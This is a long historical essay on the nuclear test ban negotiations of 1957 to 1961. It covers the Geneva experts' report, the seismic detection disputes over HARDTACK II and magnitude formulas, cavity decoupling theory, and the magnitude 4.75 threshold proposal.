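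The 1997 totals are projections, too. Nobody can tell which patients fell ill because of fallout, particularly since doctors in those decades often used X-rays or radium to treat children's minor complaints. The doses, though, rest on far better evidence than the 1950s estimates, which failed because they relied on measurements of too little milk, and of the wrong milk.

### What people made of the evidence

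Fallout became an election issue in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for a test ban. Eisenhower replied that the country needed tests to avoid a military disadvantage, and he won the election. The thousands of signatures on Pauling's petition and the 300,000 teeth from St. Louis are evidence that many scientists and parents cared a great deal about fallout. But these people chose to take part, so we cannot use their numbers to estimate what share of the public wanted tests to stop.

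The US mission's cable of May 1958 is better evidence of what governments thought the public believed. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador, accepted that the risks of testing were statistically only a fraction of those from medical and natural radiation, but expected this to make little difference. He thought people would oppose any danger from tests, however small, and that the authority of the United Nations would draw worldwide attention to the subject. He expected few people to be persuaded that Western defence justified some radiation, partly because most of the military benefits were secret and officials could not describe them. Lodge recommended that, if Washington was moving towards a suspension of tests, it should announce the new policy before the UN report came out.

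## 1957 to 1958: One underground test and the Geneva experts' report

In May 1958, the month of Lodge's cable, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted an American proposal for scientists from both sides to study how to detect nuclear tests. Most officials in Washington had expected him to refuse. Over the next five years, the negotiators argued less about whether fallout hurt people than about whether anyone could detect secret tests.

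### Which talks came first

Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that from 1946 the United States considered an arms agreement worthless unless a control system was already working, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. American officials thought a closed society could test secretly during an unpoliced pause and overtake them. Soviet officials suspected that inspectors who arrived before anyone had promised to stop testing would mainly be spying. The order also mattered because scientists' doubts could block a ban if technical talks came first, whereas scientists would only have to design the best controls they could if governments had already agreed to a ban.

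At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet side offered a two- or three-year pause in testing, with control posts on its territory. But the United States insisted on linking a test ban to other measures, above all an end to making material for weapons. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with the negotiators, describes Senate hearings that exposed the weakness of this position. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission said that policing an end to production would take at least 3,000 inspectors inside the Soviet Union. Other witnesses thought that 10 to 25 stations there would be enough to police a test ban.

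On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States was about to start a series of its own. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a "gimmick", then on 8 April proposed technical talks. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought Khrushchev was very unlikely to agree but expected the United States to gain in propaganda either way.

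Khrushchev refused at first. Eisenhower tried again on 28 April, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets took this to mean that a ban would follow the talks, while the Americans understood that the talks were to establish whether a ban was feasible. The State Department had drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the two agencies most opposed to a ban.

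### RAINIER

When Khrushchev accepted, scientists had records from only one contained underground nuclear explosion. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had developed underground testing largely because of fallout. In 1956 its staff had waited up to three weeks at a time for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. On 19 September 1957 they exploded a 1.7-kiloton device, called RAINIER, deep under the Nevada test site. They prepared the shot quickly, with few instruments, and were not trying to learn how far away it could be detected. But the government had announced the test in advance, and a number of seismological stations tried to record it without pay.

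The Atomic Energy Commission then stated publicly that no station more than 250 miles away had detected the explosion. After an outcry from scientists who knew this was wrong, it raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, the distance to a station near Fairbanks, Alaska. The error suited the Commission's policy, since nobody could monitor a test ban across the Soviet Union with instruments that could not detect explosions beyond 250 miles.

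The corrected figure, however, was too encouraging. The Alaskan recording shows many signals of about the same size within 24 hours, and probably no one would have noticed RAINIER's without knowing when to look. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide send out waves as strong as RAINIER's. Without advance notice, analysts would have had to match the signals recorded at different stations before they could locate the event.

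Finding physical proof was hard too. Investigators knew exactly where the device had exploded, but they still needed more than two months to reach any radioactive material from it.

### The Bethe Panel

In January 1958 the White House asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe to study whether a test ban could be monitored and what each side would lose by it. The members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and none was a seismologist.

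In March they reported to the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. Their declassified report calls for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, though later accounts often say that they asked for 24 in the Soviet Union. They also wanted mobile inspection teams with immediate access to suspicious places, and flights over parts of both countries.

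Each year about 2,500 disturbances in the two countries produced signals equivalent to an explosion of one kiloton or more. The panel thought seismic stations could identify about 88 per cent of them as earthquakes, which left some 300 that might be explosions. For signals equivalent to five kilotons or more, about 35 a year would remain unidentified. Ignoring signals below five kilotons would therefore cut the number of suspicious events, and of possible inspections, more than eightfold.

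The panel's own papers show that Teller exaggerated when he objected that it had completely ignored deliberate evasion. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay (1958), the council's executive secretary, announced a report whose five appendices included "Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground", by Bethe and Harold Brown of Livermore. The panel also warned that some kinds of ground might transmit much less of an explosion's energy than the rock at RAINIER had, so that a large test could look small. But its figures described the strength of a signal rather than the yield of the bomb, and Teller was right that they made no allowance for a government that found a way to weaken the signal.

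The panel noted that a network might deter such a government without catching every test, if it made the risk of exposure too high. The CIA's member thought that far fewer stations would be enough for that. The members could not agree on whether a ban would benefit the United States militarily. When Bethe presented the findings in April, the council spent about forty minutes on the military balance and five on detection.

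Nobody in the administration decided how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate. This helps explain why public estimates of the number of stations needed in the Soviet Union varied so much. One scientist told the Senate that ten would be enough, while the seismologist Frank Press said even a hundred might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more.

### What the experts agreed in Geneva

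The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led a Western team of American, British, French and Canadian scientists. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, who came with colleagues from Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, whereas the Americans brought only junior diplomats, as advisers. Dulles had told reporters that the conference was "a purely scientific technical matter" and that he saw no need for political guidance.

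For tests in the air, the experts agreed that listening posts could detect the pressure wave of a one-kiloton explosion at heights up to 30 kilometres, and perhaps 50. Explosions also emit a radio pulse, but more than 1,000 kilometres away it is hard to tell from lightning. Radioactive debris is the only conclusive proof that an explosion was nuclear. Ground posts could collect it within five to 20 days, and aircraft within two to five.

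For several weeks the Soviet scientists resisted the use of aircraft, evidently because they were concerned about spying. They eventually accepted flights over national territory if the country being overflown supplied the aircraft, set the route beforehand and carried foreign observers.

Tests at sea caused little difficulty, because underwater instruments can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. Neither side offered any measurements for tests at very high altitude or in space. The experts discussed satellites that would detect gamma rays and neutrons, but recommended no equipment.

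Neither side would say how well its own secret detection system worked. Fedorov once tried to impress the Americans by announcing that Soviet instruments had detected 32 explosions in that summer's Pacific tests. Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed, so they concluded that the Soviet list came from a source other than instruments. Jacobson and Stein suggest that Soviet ships had been listening to American radio traffic.

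### Why underground tests were the hard case

For a contained explosion, the experts had only seismic waves to rely on, and they had to extrapolate from RAINIER to estimate the waves at other yields. One explosion cannot determine both constants in the formula that links magnitude to yield. The Soviet scientists wanted to fill the gap with theory and data from chemical explosions, and they were consistently more optimistic than their Western colleagues.

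Most American seismologists trusted only first motion, the direction in which the ground moves when the P-wave arrives, to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down.

One clear downward movement is therefore enough to rule out an explosion, but an earthquake can also cause upward movements at every station if the stations all lie in directions in which it pushed. If each station had an even chance of lying in such a direction, five stations would all record an upward movement for one earthquake in 32. The real share is higher, because in some kinds of earthquake nearly all the waves that reach distant stations begin with a push.

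The method also needs a strong signal, since the first movement is often small and background noise can hide it. A technician could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, so the Western scientists refused to rely on existing seismic stations run entirely by the country under suspicion.

### Three networks

The two sides and the British put forward three designs for a worldwide network:

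| Design | Control posts | What determined the spacing | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | Sound waves from explosions in the air | By Western estimates, identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 and 90% at 20 |
| American | About 650 | Clear first motion at five stations | Identifies 90% of explosions at 1 kiloton |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus about ten ships | The American method, with a higher threshold | Rules out 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, and a small share at 1 |

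The Soviet design needed so few posts because sound from an explosion in the air carries further than a readable first motion. Fedorov proposed to rely on existing seismic stations for the rest. The American delegation presented its figure, worked out by Harold Brown and the RAND Corporation physicist Richard Latter, as a calculation, not a proposal. Fedorov made clear that his government would not accept so many posts. On 5 August the British physicist William Penney introduced the compromise, with posts about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and further apart elsewhere, each with some ten seismometers and a staff of about 30.

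The experts' 90 per cent figure for the British design was the share of earthquakes that the network could recognise as earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) instead describes the network as able to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. No seismic record could positively identify a deep nuclear explosion. It would be listed as an unexplained event, along with the remaining tenth of the earthquakes, and only a visit to the site could prove what it was.

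Scoville, who had been the CIA's member of the Bethe Panel, describes the conference from inside the Western delegation in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. By his account, many of the American delegates went to Geneva believing that Moscow wanted to keep testing in secret while a ban held back the West, and all the Western representatives who discussed the subject with one another changed their views during the conference. Scoville concluded that Moscow had no present intention of testing secretly, partly because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a network that worked down to one kiloton. That is weak evidence, because they also maintained that about a hundred posts could do the job, so they could press for such a network without conceding much. Their concessions are stronger evidence. They calculated that a five-kiloton network needed 130 posts, but they accepted the Western figure, which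 meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, and they accepted inspection in principle.

### What the experts left open

The experts expected that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, each equivalent to about five kilotons, would remain unidentified. The lower figure was the Soviet estimate and the higher one the American. The Western scientists wanted an inspection to follow automatically whenever an event met agreed criteria. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. In their report, the experts wrote only that the control body "can send an inspection group", which the West could read as a right to inspect and the Soviet Union as an option it could block.

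The experts said little about how an inspection would work. Seismic records would locate an event to within about five miles, leaving inspectors nearly 80 square miles to search for fresh tunnels, excavations or signs of supplies. They might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The experts also did not settle who would staff the control posts. Fedorov thought one or two foreigners at each would be enough, and the Western scientists declined to discuss the question because it was political.

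The experts had already made a larger political decision by choosing a threshold. Fisk had suggested describing all three networks, with the strengths and limits of each, so that governments could choose. Fedorov would accept only a report that recommended one. Fisk asked Washington whether the British network left an acceptable risk, and got no assurance that it did. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend the British network anyway.

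### From a report to a pause

In their communiqué of 21 August, the experts announced that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Jacobson and Stein think most people took this to mean simply that a test ban could be policed. The limitations were serious. The evidence on underground tests came from one explosion, the experts had discussed concealment only in passing, and they had not defined the inspections on which the whole system depended.

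The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban on the basis of the report. The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of talks on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not test. He also offered to extend the pause year by year if the inspection system was working and governments were making progress on other arms control measures. Britain made a similar offer.

The experts' report made this offer possible, but it seems to have changed few minds in Washington. The State Department wanted to respond to public opinion and avoid another propaganda defeat like the one in March. The CIA favoured anything that might open up Soviet society. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission still thought a ban without other arms control measures would endanger the country. They got the link to those measures, and the one-year limit softened their opposition to the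 pause. The United States had proposed the conference and had long blamed the failure of disarmament on the lack of agreed controls, so it would have had trouble refusing to negotiate once both sides' scientists agreed.

Khrushchev accepted the date but attacked the conditions. He pointed out that a year was exactly the time needed to prepare another series of tests. He endorsed all the experts' recommendations but said in the same interview that modern science could already detect any explosion. It was unclear whether he accepted the need for an international network.

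All three powers used the remaining weeks to test. American staff called their effort "Operation Deadline" and added shots planned for later. The Soviet Union resumed on 30 September and carried out fourteen explosions in less than four weeks. The last American shot went off shortly before midnight on 30 October, and the negotiations opened in Geneva the next day. Several of that autumn's American tests were underground, and their seismic records soon cast doubt on the experts' estimates.

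## 1959 to 1960: New data, rival formulas and the hidden explosion

The American HARDTACK II tests of October 1958 gave seismologists their first chance to check the Geneva experts' estimates against underground nuclear explosions other than RAINIER. Sources differ on how much data the tests produced. Barth counts seven underground shots, five of which produced significant seismic waves, and puts the largest, BLANCA, at 22 kilotons. Jacobson and Stein, like Richards and Zavales, count eight shots and think only two gave enough data to judge a monitoring network: LOGAN, at 5 kilotons, and BLANCA, at 19. The disagreement over BLANCA's yield matters little because it changes the expected magnitude by less than a tenth of a unit.

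### How 5 kilotons became 20

The ground waves had only about 60 per cent of the amplitude that scientists had predicted from RAINIER. On a logarithmic scale this is a drop of about 0.2 (log 0.6 = −0.22), and American seismologists cut their magnitude for RAINIER itself from 4.25 to 4.06. Jacobson and Stein explain that the earlier figure was an average of readings from the seven stations near the test that had recorded RAINIER. It left out three other stations within the same distance that had recorded nothing, where the signal was weakest.

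First motion, the experts' main sign for telling earthquakes from explosions, was also harder to read. Seismologists had assumed they could trust it if the movement was twice as large as the background noise, but they now thought it had to be three times as large.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look for ways of improving the network. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel estimated how many earthquakes on land the network would fail to identify each year:

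| Estimate | Equivalent to 5 kilotons or more | 10 kilotons or more | 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, 1958 | 20 to 100 | – | – |
| Same network, HARDTACK II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Improved network, HARDTACK II data | 300 | 40 | 15 |

At 20 kilotons, the network would leave about 60 earthquakes a year unidentified, roughly the number the experts had promised at 5 kilotons, so American officials said the threshold had risen from 5 to 20. The panel thought that using 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, and other signs besides first motion, would restore part of the lost capability.

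Officials had already settled on the new threshold before the panel met. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* covers a meeting on 30 December 1958. The briefing paper for that meeting moved the threshold to about 20 kilotons on "admittedly inadequate data". James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists in Geneva, told the meeting that further tests could change the calculations in either direction, and that the new data mainly affected identification and hardly affected detection.

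A month earlier, the scientists who first briefed the Western negotiators had thought the change was within experimental error. The margin of error on a magnitude near 4 was plus or minus 0.4, twice the correction to RAINIER. The President's Science Advisory Committee approved the new figures anyway, and some of its members later felt it had acted too hastily.

People who already opposed a complete ban immediately used the results to support their position. On 23 December the Atomic Energy Commission had written to the State Department proposing to negotiate a ban on atmospheric tests and leave underground tests for later. Senator Albert Gore, who had suggested a similar limit before the results, announced that "events have sustained my position".

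### Moscow rejects the data

The officials decided to tell the Soviet delegation before the press, so that a leak would not look like bad faith. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, gave the findings to Semen Tsarapkin, now his Soviet counterpart, and proposed that scientists from both sides study them. Tsarapkin accused the West of trying to undermine the talks or create openings for its spies. He argued that the experts' report was the agreed basis for a treaty, that the future control organisation could deal with new findings, and that scientific progress would make detection easier.

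Two Soviet scientists, one of them the seismologist Yuri Riznichenko, replied in *Pravda* on 20 January. They objected that the American instruments did not match the experts' specification and that temporary stations had too much weight in the averages. They also said that BLANCA had lost energy by blowing out of the ground, but the ground had caved in instead, several seconds after the seismic waves had left. Finally, they objected that the correction to RAINIER fell within the margin of error. They were right about this, and the first American scientists to report the results had thought the same.

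The Soviet government had a practical reason to resist. In December the Western delegations had proposed inspecting every unidentified event equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and a fifth of the smaller ones. On the Berkner Panel's figures, this would have meant more than 1,500 inspections a year worldwide instead of 20 to 100. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, gave the Senate an estimate of 700 to 3,000 unidentified events. Richards and Zavales report that he placed 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China, although Jacobson and Stein give 100 to 600. On 30 January the Soviet Union demanded a veto over each inspection, and would probably have done so even without the new data.

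That month the United States also stopped linking a test ban to progress in other disarmament. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission did not object strongly, and Jacobson and Stein suggest that both agencies no longer expected an adequate treaty. In April Eisenhower offered to ban only the tests that were easy to police, those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused, saying that testing would continue underground and in space.

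### The scientists meet again

In November 1959 the Soviets agreed to a second meeting of seismic experts, called Technical Working Group 2. Fisk, Yevgeni Fedorov and William Penney again led the American, Soviet and British scientists. The group met 21 times between 25 November and 18 December. The Americans wanted to reassess what the Geneva network could do, while Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and called the American findings merely "views".

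American and Soviet scientists argued first about the seismograph. American stations had recorded HARDTACK II with one designed by Hugo Benioff, which American seismologists considered the best available for the short, quick waves that explosions send over long distances. Soviet scientists claimed that it distorted signals and did not meet the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph met that specification, including the Soviet ones.

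In the second week the delegations discovered that the English and Russian versions of the specification differed, so each side could read it as a description of its own instruments. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and on 9 December set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used in HARDTACK II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading recorded its first motion much less clearly than the other did. The Soviet scientists still maintained that the HARDTACK II data were irrelevant because the instruments did not match the specification exactly.

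### Two lines through the same explosions

The two delegations also drew different conclusions from the readings. To relate magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons, the Americans proposed

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet scientists proposed

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 1 kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2, a gap of 0.55. At 5 kilotons, they give 4.35 and 4.67, a gap of 0.32. The gap closes at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute mattered most for the small explosions that a cheating government would be most likely to hide.

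Much of the difference came from which readings each side counted. For BLANCA the Americans averaged the readings from all their stations and got 4.8. Riznichenko left out two stations in southern California whose readings were unusually low, along with every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, and got 5.1. The Soviet scientists also excluded the smaller explosions when they fitted their formula.

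Riznichenko excluded the middle distances, which seismologists call the shadow zone, because seismic waves are weak there. A layer hundreds of kilometres down in the Earth slows the waves and spreads them out, so little of their energy reaches the surface between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source. Beyond that distance they become strong again. Averaging readings from the shadow zone without correcting for the weakening gives a magnitude that is too low.

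Throwing out low readings creates an error in the other direction, as happened with the RAINIER estimate, which left out three stations that detected no signal. The American mathematician John Tukey told Riznichenko that almost any other statistician would look at someone who used his method "in a very peculiar way". A good correction for the shadow zone would have answered both objections, but it needed many reliable readings. Fewer than thirty of the American stations that recorded LOGAN and BLANCA had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

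The delegations could not agree on a magnitude scale. Seismologists used three that did not quite match, and the first, the local scale, applied only to nearby earthquakes. Riznichenko hinted that someone who wanted low magnitudes would choose the local scale, and Romney called his argument an "incredibly complicated distortion". Fedorov said the discussion was turning into "horse-trading".

These choices determined how many earthquakes the network would have to sort through. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common for each unit down the magnitude scale, so if a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 rather than 4.2, about 3.5 (10<sup>0.55</sup>) times as many earthquakes are at least as strong as the explosion. The experts of 1958 had estimated that there were 10,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists estimated 7,400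 and then, in their final report, 3,000.

Dividing 25,000 by 3.5 gives about 7,000, so the formulas alone nearly explain the first Soviet figure. The drop to 3,000 must have come from other assumptions. Analysts could rule out many of the earthquakes in these totals, so the number of suspicious events was smaller.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that scientists had good counts of small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. He said estimates for the rest of the world, particularly the Soviet Union, were more uncertain than the entire change caused by HARDTACK II. He thought people in the United States had probably overemphasised that change. Fisk also said during the talks that the trouble with first motion mattered more than the change.

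The scientists also disagreed about which events inspectors should visit. Under the Soviet draft, the control organisation would class an event as an earthquake if it lay under a densely populated area or deeper than anyone could have drilled. The Americans objected that the Soviet rules as a whole would have classed LOGAN and BLANCA as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that the American draft would leave most events under suspicion. An American study made during HARDTACK II had found that inspectors had only a small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a secret underground test. Fisk mentioned this, but his delegation chose not to stress it.

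### Divided by nationality

Barth read the verbatim records and found that the scientists' positions divided entirely by nationality. No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph and no American criticised it. The Americans disagreed widely about a test ban. Hans Bethe wanted one and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, opposed it, but both argued that the new data were relevant and that the Soviet reading of them was too optimistic.

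This does not prove that either government told its scientists what to say. Fisk and other senior officials, including the secretary of state, drew up the Americans' terms of reference a few days before the meeting. They asked the scientists to update the estimates of the network, discuss improvements and find criteria for identification and inspection. Barth found no instruction to stress disagreement with the Soviet side, and he believes that the Americans were genuinely worried about small explosions. He found the Soviet side determined to save the 1958 conclusions under all circumstances, but he found no evidence that its scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

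Transcripts of official meetings are unlikely to contain such evidence, since someone arguing under orders would hardly say so there. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that the scientists had political instructions and could not accept any finding that made the network look weaker. The Americans also faced political limits, though these may have been self-imposed. Fisk said his team had to be "as careful and as conservative as we could". For a scientist who distrusted Moscow, being conservative meant assuming weak signals and many earthquakes, while a Soviet scientist who wanted an early treaty had reason to assume the opposite.

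The British delegation's separate report mostly supported the American conclusions but disagreed about magnitudes and the number of equivalent earthquakes. Britain had not yet tested underground and wanted a treaty, so it wasn't neutral either.

The working group finished with four annexes. One listed agreed improvements in equipment and technique, and the other three gave the delegations' separate views. At the final session Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity. On 29 December Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" and declared the United States free to resume testing, but said it would announce any resumption in advance.

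### What seismologists found later

Later tests showed that the right formula for Nevada lay between the two. The 1981 formula for that site gives magnitudes of 3.92 at 1 kiloton and 4.49 at 5 kilotons, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet values of 1959. For the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where underground nuclear testing had not yet begun in 1959, the 1992 formula gives 4.45 and 4.97. Explosions there produced stronger waves than even the Soviet scientists had predicted. These comparisons are approximate because of the confusion over magnitude scales in 1959.

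Romney's estimate for the Soviet Union and China did much worse. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists had found the number of earthquakes there that they could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion to be approximately zero a year. Romney had said 100 to 500. His estimate combined three quantities, and he was too pessimistic about each of them:

- He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year worldwide. The modern figure is about 7,500.
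- He thought that the Geneva network could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5. Richards and Zavales give 3 to 3.5, even for a sparser network.
- He was apparently using the formula M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, which gives a 5-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.37. In Kazakhstan it would have been 4.97.

The first error inflated the estimated number of earthquakes by a factor of about 2.7. The third, a gap of 0.6 in magnitude, inflated it by a further factor of about four. Correcting both would reduce 100 to 500 events to between 10 and 50. Better instruments and better ways of telling earthquakes from explosions removed the rest.

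Romney could not have known most of this in 1959, when nobody had recorded a nuclear explosion in Kazakh rock. Even so, his figures were far more precise than the evidence allowed, and they reached the Senate during an argument about whether a ban was worth having.

### The explosion in a cavity

Many American scientists in the working group worried more about a theory they had kept secret for most of the year than about HARDTACK II. Edward Teller, now director of the Livermore laboratory, had asked scientists there and at RAND how a government might evade the Geneva network. Their ideas included exploding a bomb inside a container that was porous like an eggshell or could expand like a lung. Latter, who had co-written Teller's comparison of fallout with cigarettes, went back to an idea the experts had rejected in 1958, exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity.

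The technique is called decoupling. When rock is packed tightly around a bomb, the shock crushes the rock nearby and pushes it permanently outward, and this push generates strong seismic waves. In a cavity the energy first spreads through the air inside, so the pressure on the walls is much lower. It is roughly

P = 0.2 E/V

where E is the energy of the explosion, V is the volume of the cavity, and 0.2 is an approximate value for very hot air. If the pressure is low enough, the walls bulge slightly and spring back without breaking, and the waves that leave are much weaker.

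By Latter's theory, a 10-kiloton explosion 3,000 feet underground needed a spherical cavity 360 feet across to muffle it. The formula gives a pressure of about 120 atmospheres in the cavity, compared with roughly 200 from the weight of the rock above. Latter calculated that this would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300, or 2.5 units of magnitude. Under the American formula, a 300-kiloton explosion would then look like one of 1 kiloton. But the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so at the same depth 300 kilotons would need a cavity about 1,100 feet across.

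Bethe had told the 1958 conference that a cavity could not muffle an explosion. When he saw Latter's work, he accepted it and estimated that a cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of 700. He later helped present the theory to the Soviet scientists and had to admit that his earlier calculations were wrong. He wrote that he felt "deeply embarrassed" because the theory implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. Bethe wanted a test ban and Latter did not, so their agreement is good evidence that the physics was sound.

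The Berkner Panel heard both estimates but wrote only that decoupling could weaken signals "by a factor of ten or more". Richards and Zavales describe this conclusion as less pessimistic than Latter's. Jacobson and Stein call it grossly misleading because it greatly understated what the government's own scientists believed, though they allow that the panel may have been cautious about an untested theory. Latter's paper did not become public until 22 December 1959, partly because officials feared it would teach the Soviet Union how to cheat. Until then, people who were mainly worried about decoupling had to argue in public about HARDTACK II, and their opponents could not respond to their main concern.

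In Geneva, one Soviet scientist said that a cavity would make almost no difference, and another said that it might strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end weapons testing or to prevent it from ending. After informal meetings, the Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said there was no proof that it would work in practice.

British scientists had exploded small charges of TNT in cavities that summer, and the results tended to confirm the theory. Between December 1959 and March 1960 the United States ran similar tests with chemical explosives in salt, called Project COWBOY. These also supported the theory but indicated a factor below 300.

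The United States tested decoupling with nuclear explosions several years later, in a salt dome in Mississippi. In October 1964 a packed 5.3-kiloton explosion, SALMON, left a cavity about 34 metres across. In December 1966 a 0.38-kiloton device, STERLING, was exploded inside it. The cavity was nearly as large as Latter's theory required for that yield. The seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than those of a packed explosion of the same size, a drop of about 1.8 units of magnitude. Decoupling worked, but the reduction was about a quarter of what Latter had calculated. STERLING was also very small, and a government trying to cheat could hardly make a cavity with a 5-kiloton explosion, because other countries would notice it.

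Digging a cavity to muffle an explosion was slow and expensive. Press, who had recently served in the American delegation, estimated in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban* that a cavity would cost $5 million to $20 million and that one for a 5-kiloton explosion would take about two years to dig. Engineers could then dig them only in salt, by dissolving it with hot water, and intelligence agents might well notice so much work. Press still believed that a determined government would probably succeed. The United States later planned to dig a cavity for a 100-ton explosion in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting on the cavity, according to Richards and Zavales, who see this as a sign of how hard decoupling was even without the need for secrecy.

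Bethe proposed a network of unmanned stations a few hundred kilometres apart to pick up the weaker signals. The Soviet government would not accept so many stations on its territory. In May 1960 Soviet scientists surprised the Americans by agreeing that joint research could include nuclear explosions, if they could open and examine each device first. But they refused to allow any decoupling tests because they considered it immoral to look for better ways to hide explosions. Press thought that without such tests there would always be doubt about the treaty.

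### Magnitude 4.75

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty in stages. It would ban tests in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far up as controls could reach, and underground if they produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. The parties could lower the underground threshold as research improved the network. Inspectors would visit either 30 per cent of the unidentified events above the threshold or 20 per cent of all the events the network located, depending on whether the two sides could agree on criteria. The Americans expected either rule to mean about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

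The Americans set the threshold as a magnitude because instruments record ground motion, and the relation between ground motion and yield was exactly what the scientists had failed to agree on. Tsarapkin objected that they could not agree on magnitudes either. The American officials believed that 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons. The five formulas give very different answers:

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
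|---|---|
| Apparently behind the American proposal: 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | 19 kilotons |
| American delegation, 1959: 3.65 + log Y | 13 kilotons |
| Soviet delegation, 1959: 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 7 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Kazakhstan, published in 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

According to the two later formulas, a limit that appeared equal would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union in Kazakhstan as for the United States in Nevada, though neither government knew this in 1960.

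There was already a hint that explosions of the same yield might produce stronger waves at some sites than at others. In March 1960 Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan, and told the Americans that its waves were as strong as those of a 5-kiloton explosion under RAINIER's conditions. Latter refused to believe this without more details. Richards and Zavales would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was probably right.

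Tsarapkin also complained that the American plan would let both sides go on testing small weapons. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 threshold and a joint research programme, on condition that nobody tested below the threshold during the research, which it suggested should last four or five years. In effect, the treaty would ban the tests that instruments could check, with an unpoliced promise not to conduct smaller ones.

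Eisenhower's advisers debated this offer on 22 and 23 March. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it because it would prohibit tests that nobody could monitor. James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, thought stationing international inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be worth more than anything the United States could gain from further tests. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, pointed out that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, so a freeze would favour it. The seismic estimates had hardly changed since December, but the Defense Department had become more open to a treaty because some of its leaders now placed more value on opening up Soviet society.

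Eisenhower sided with Douglas. On 29 March he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a voluntary pause in tests below magnitude 4.75. It would begin once the three powers had signed the treaty and arranged the research, and its length was still to be agreed. By early May the Soviet Union had conditionally accepted most of this, and diplomats hoped that the heads of government would settle the remaining points at a summit in Paris. But Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the summit collapsed in the middle of the month. The Geneva talks continued, and in July the Soviet Union finally named the number of inspections it would allow each year. It offered three, but the Americans wanted about twenty.

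## 1961 to 1963: Why the ban stopped at the surface

John F. Kennedy succeeded Eisenhower in January 1961 and at first kept the American demand for about 20 inspections a year. By May his negotiators had said the number could fall to 12. On 28 August Arthur Dean, who now led them, offered to drop the magnitude 4.75 threshold, and so ban every underground test, if Moscow would accept more control posts or more inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September.

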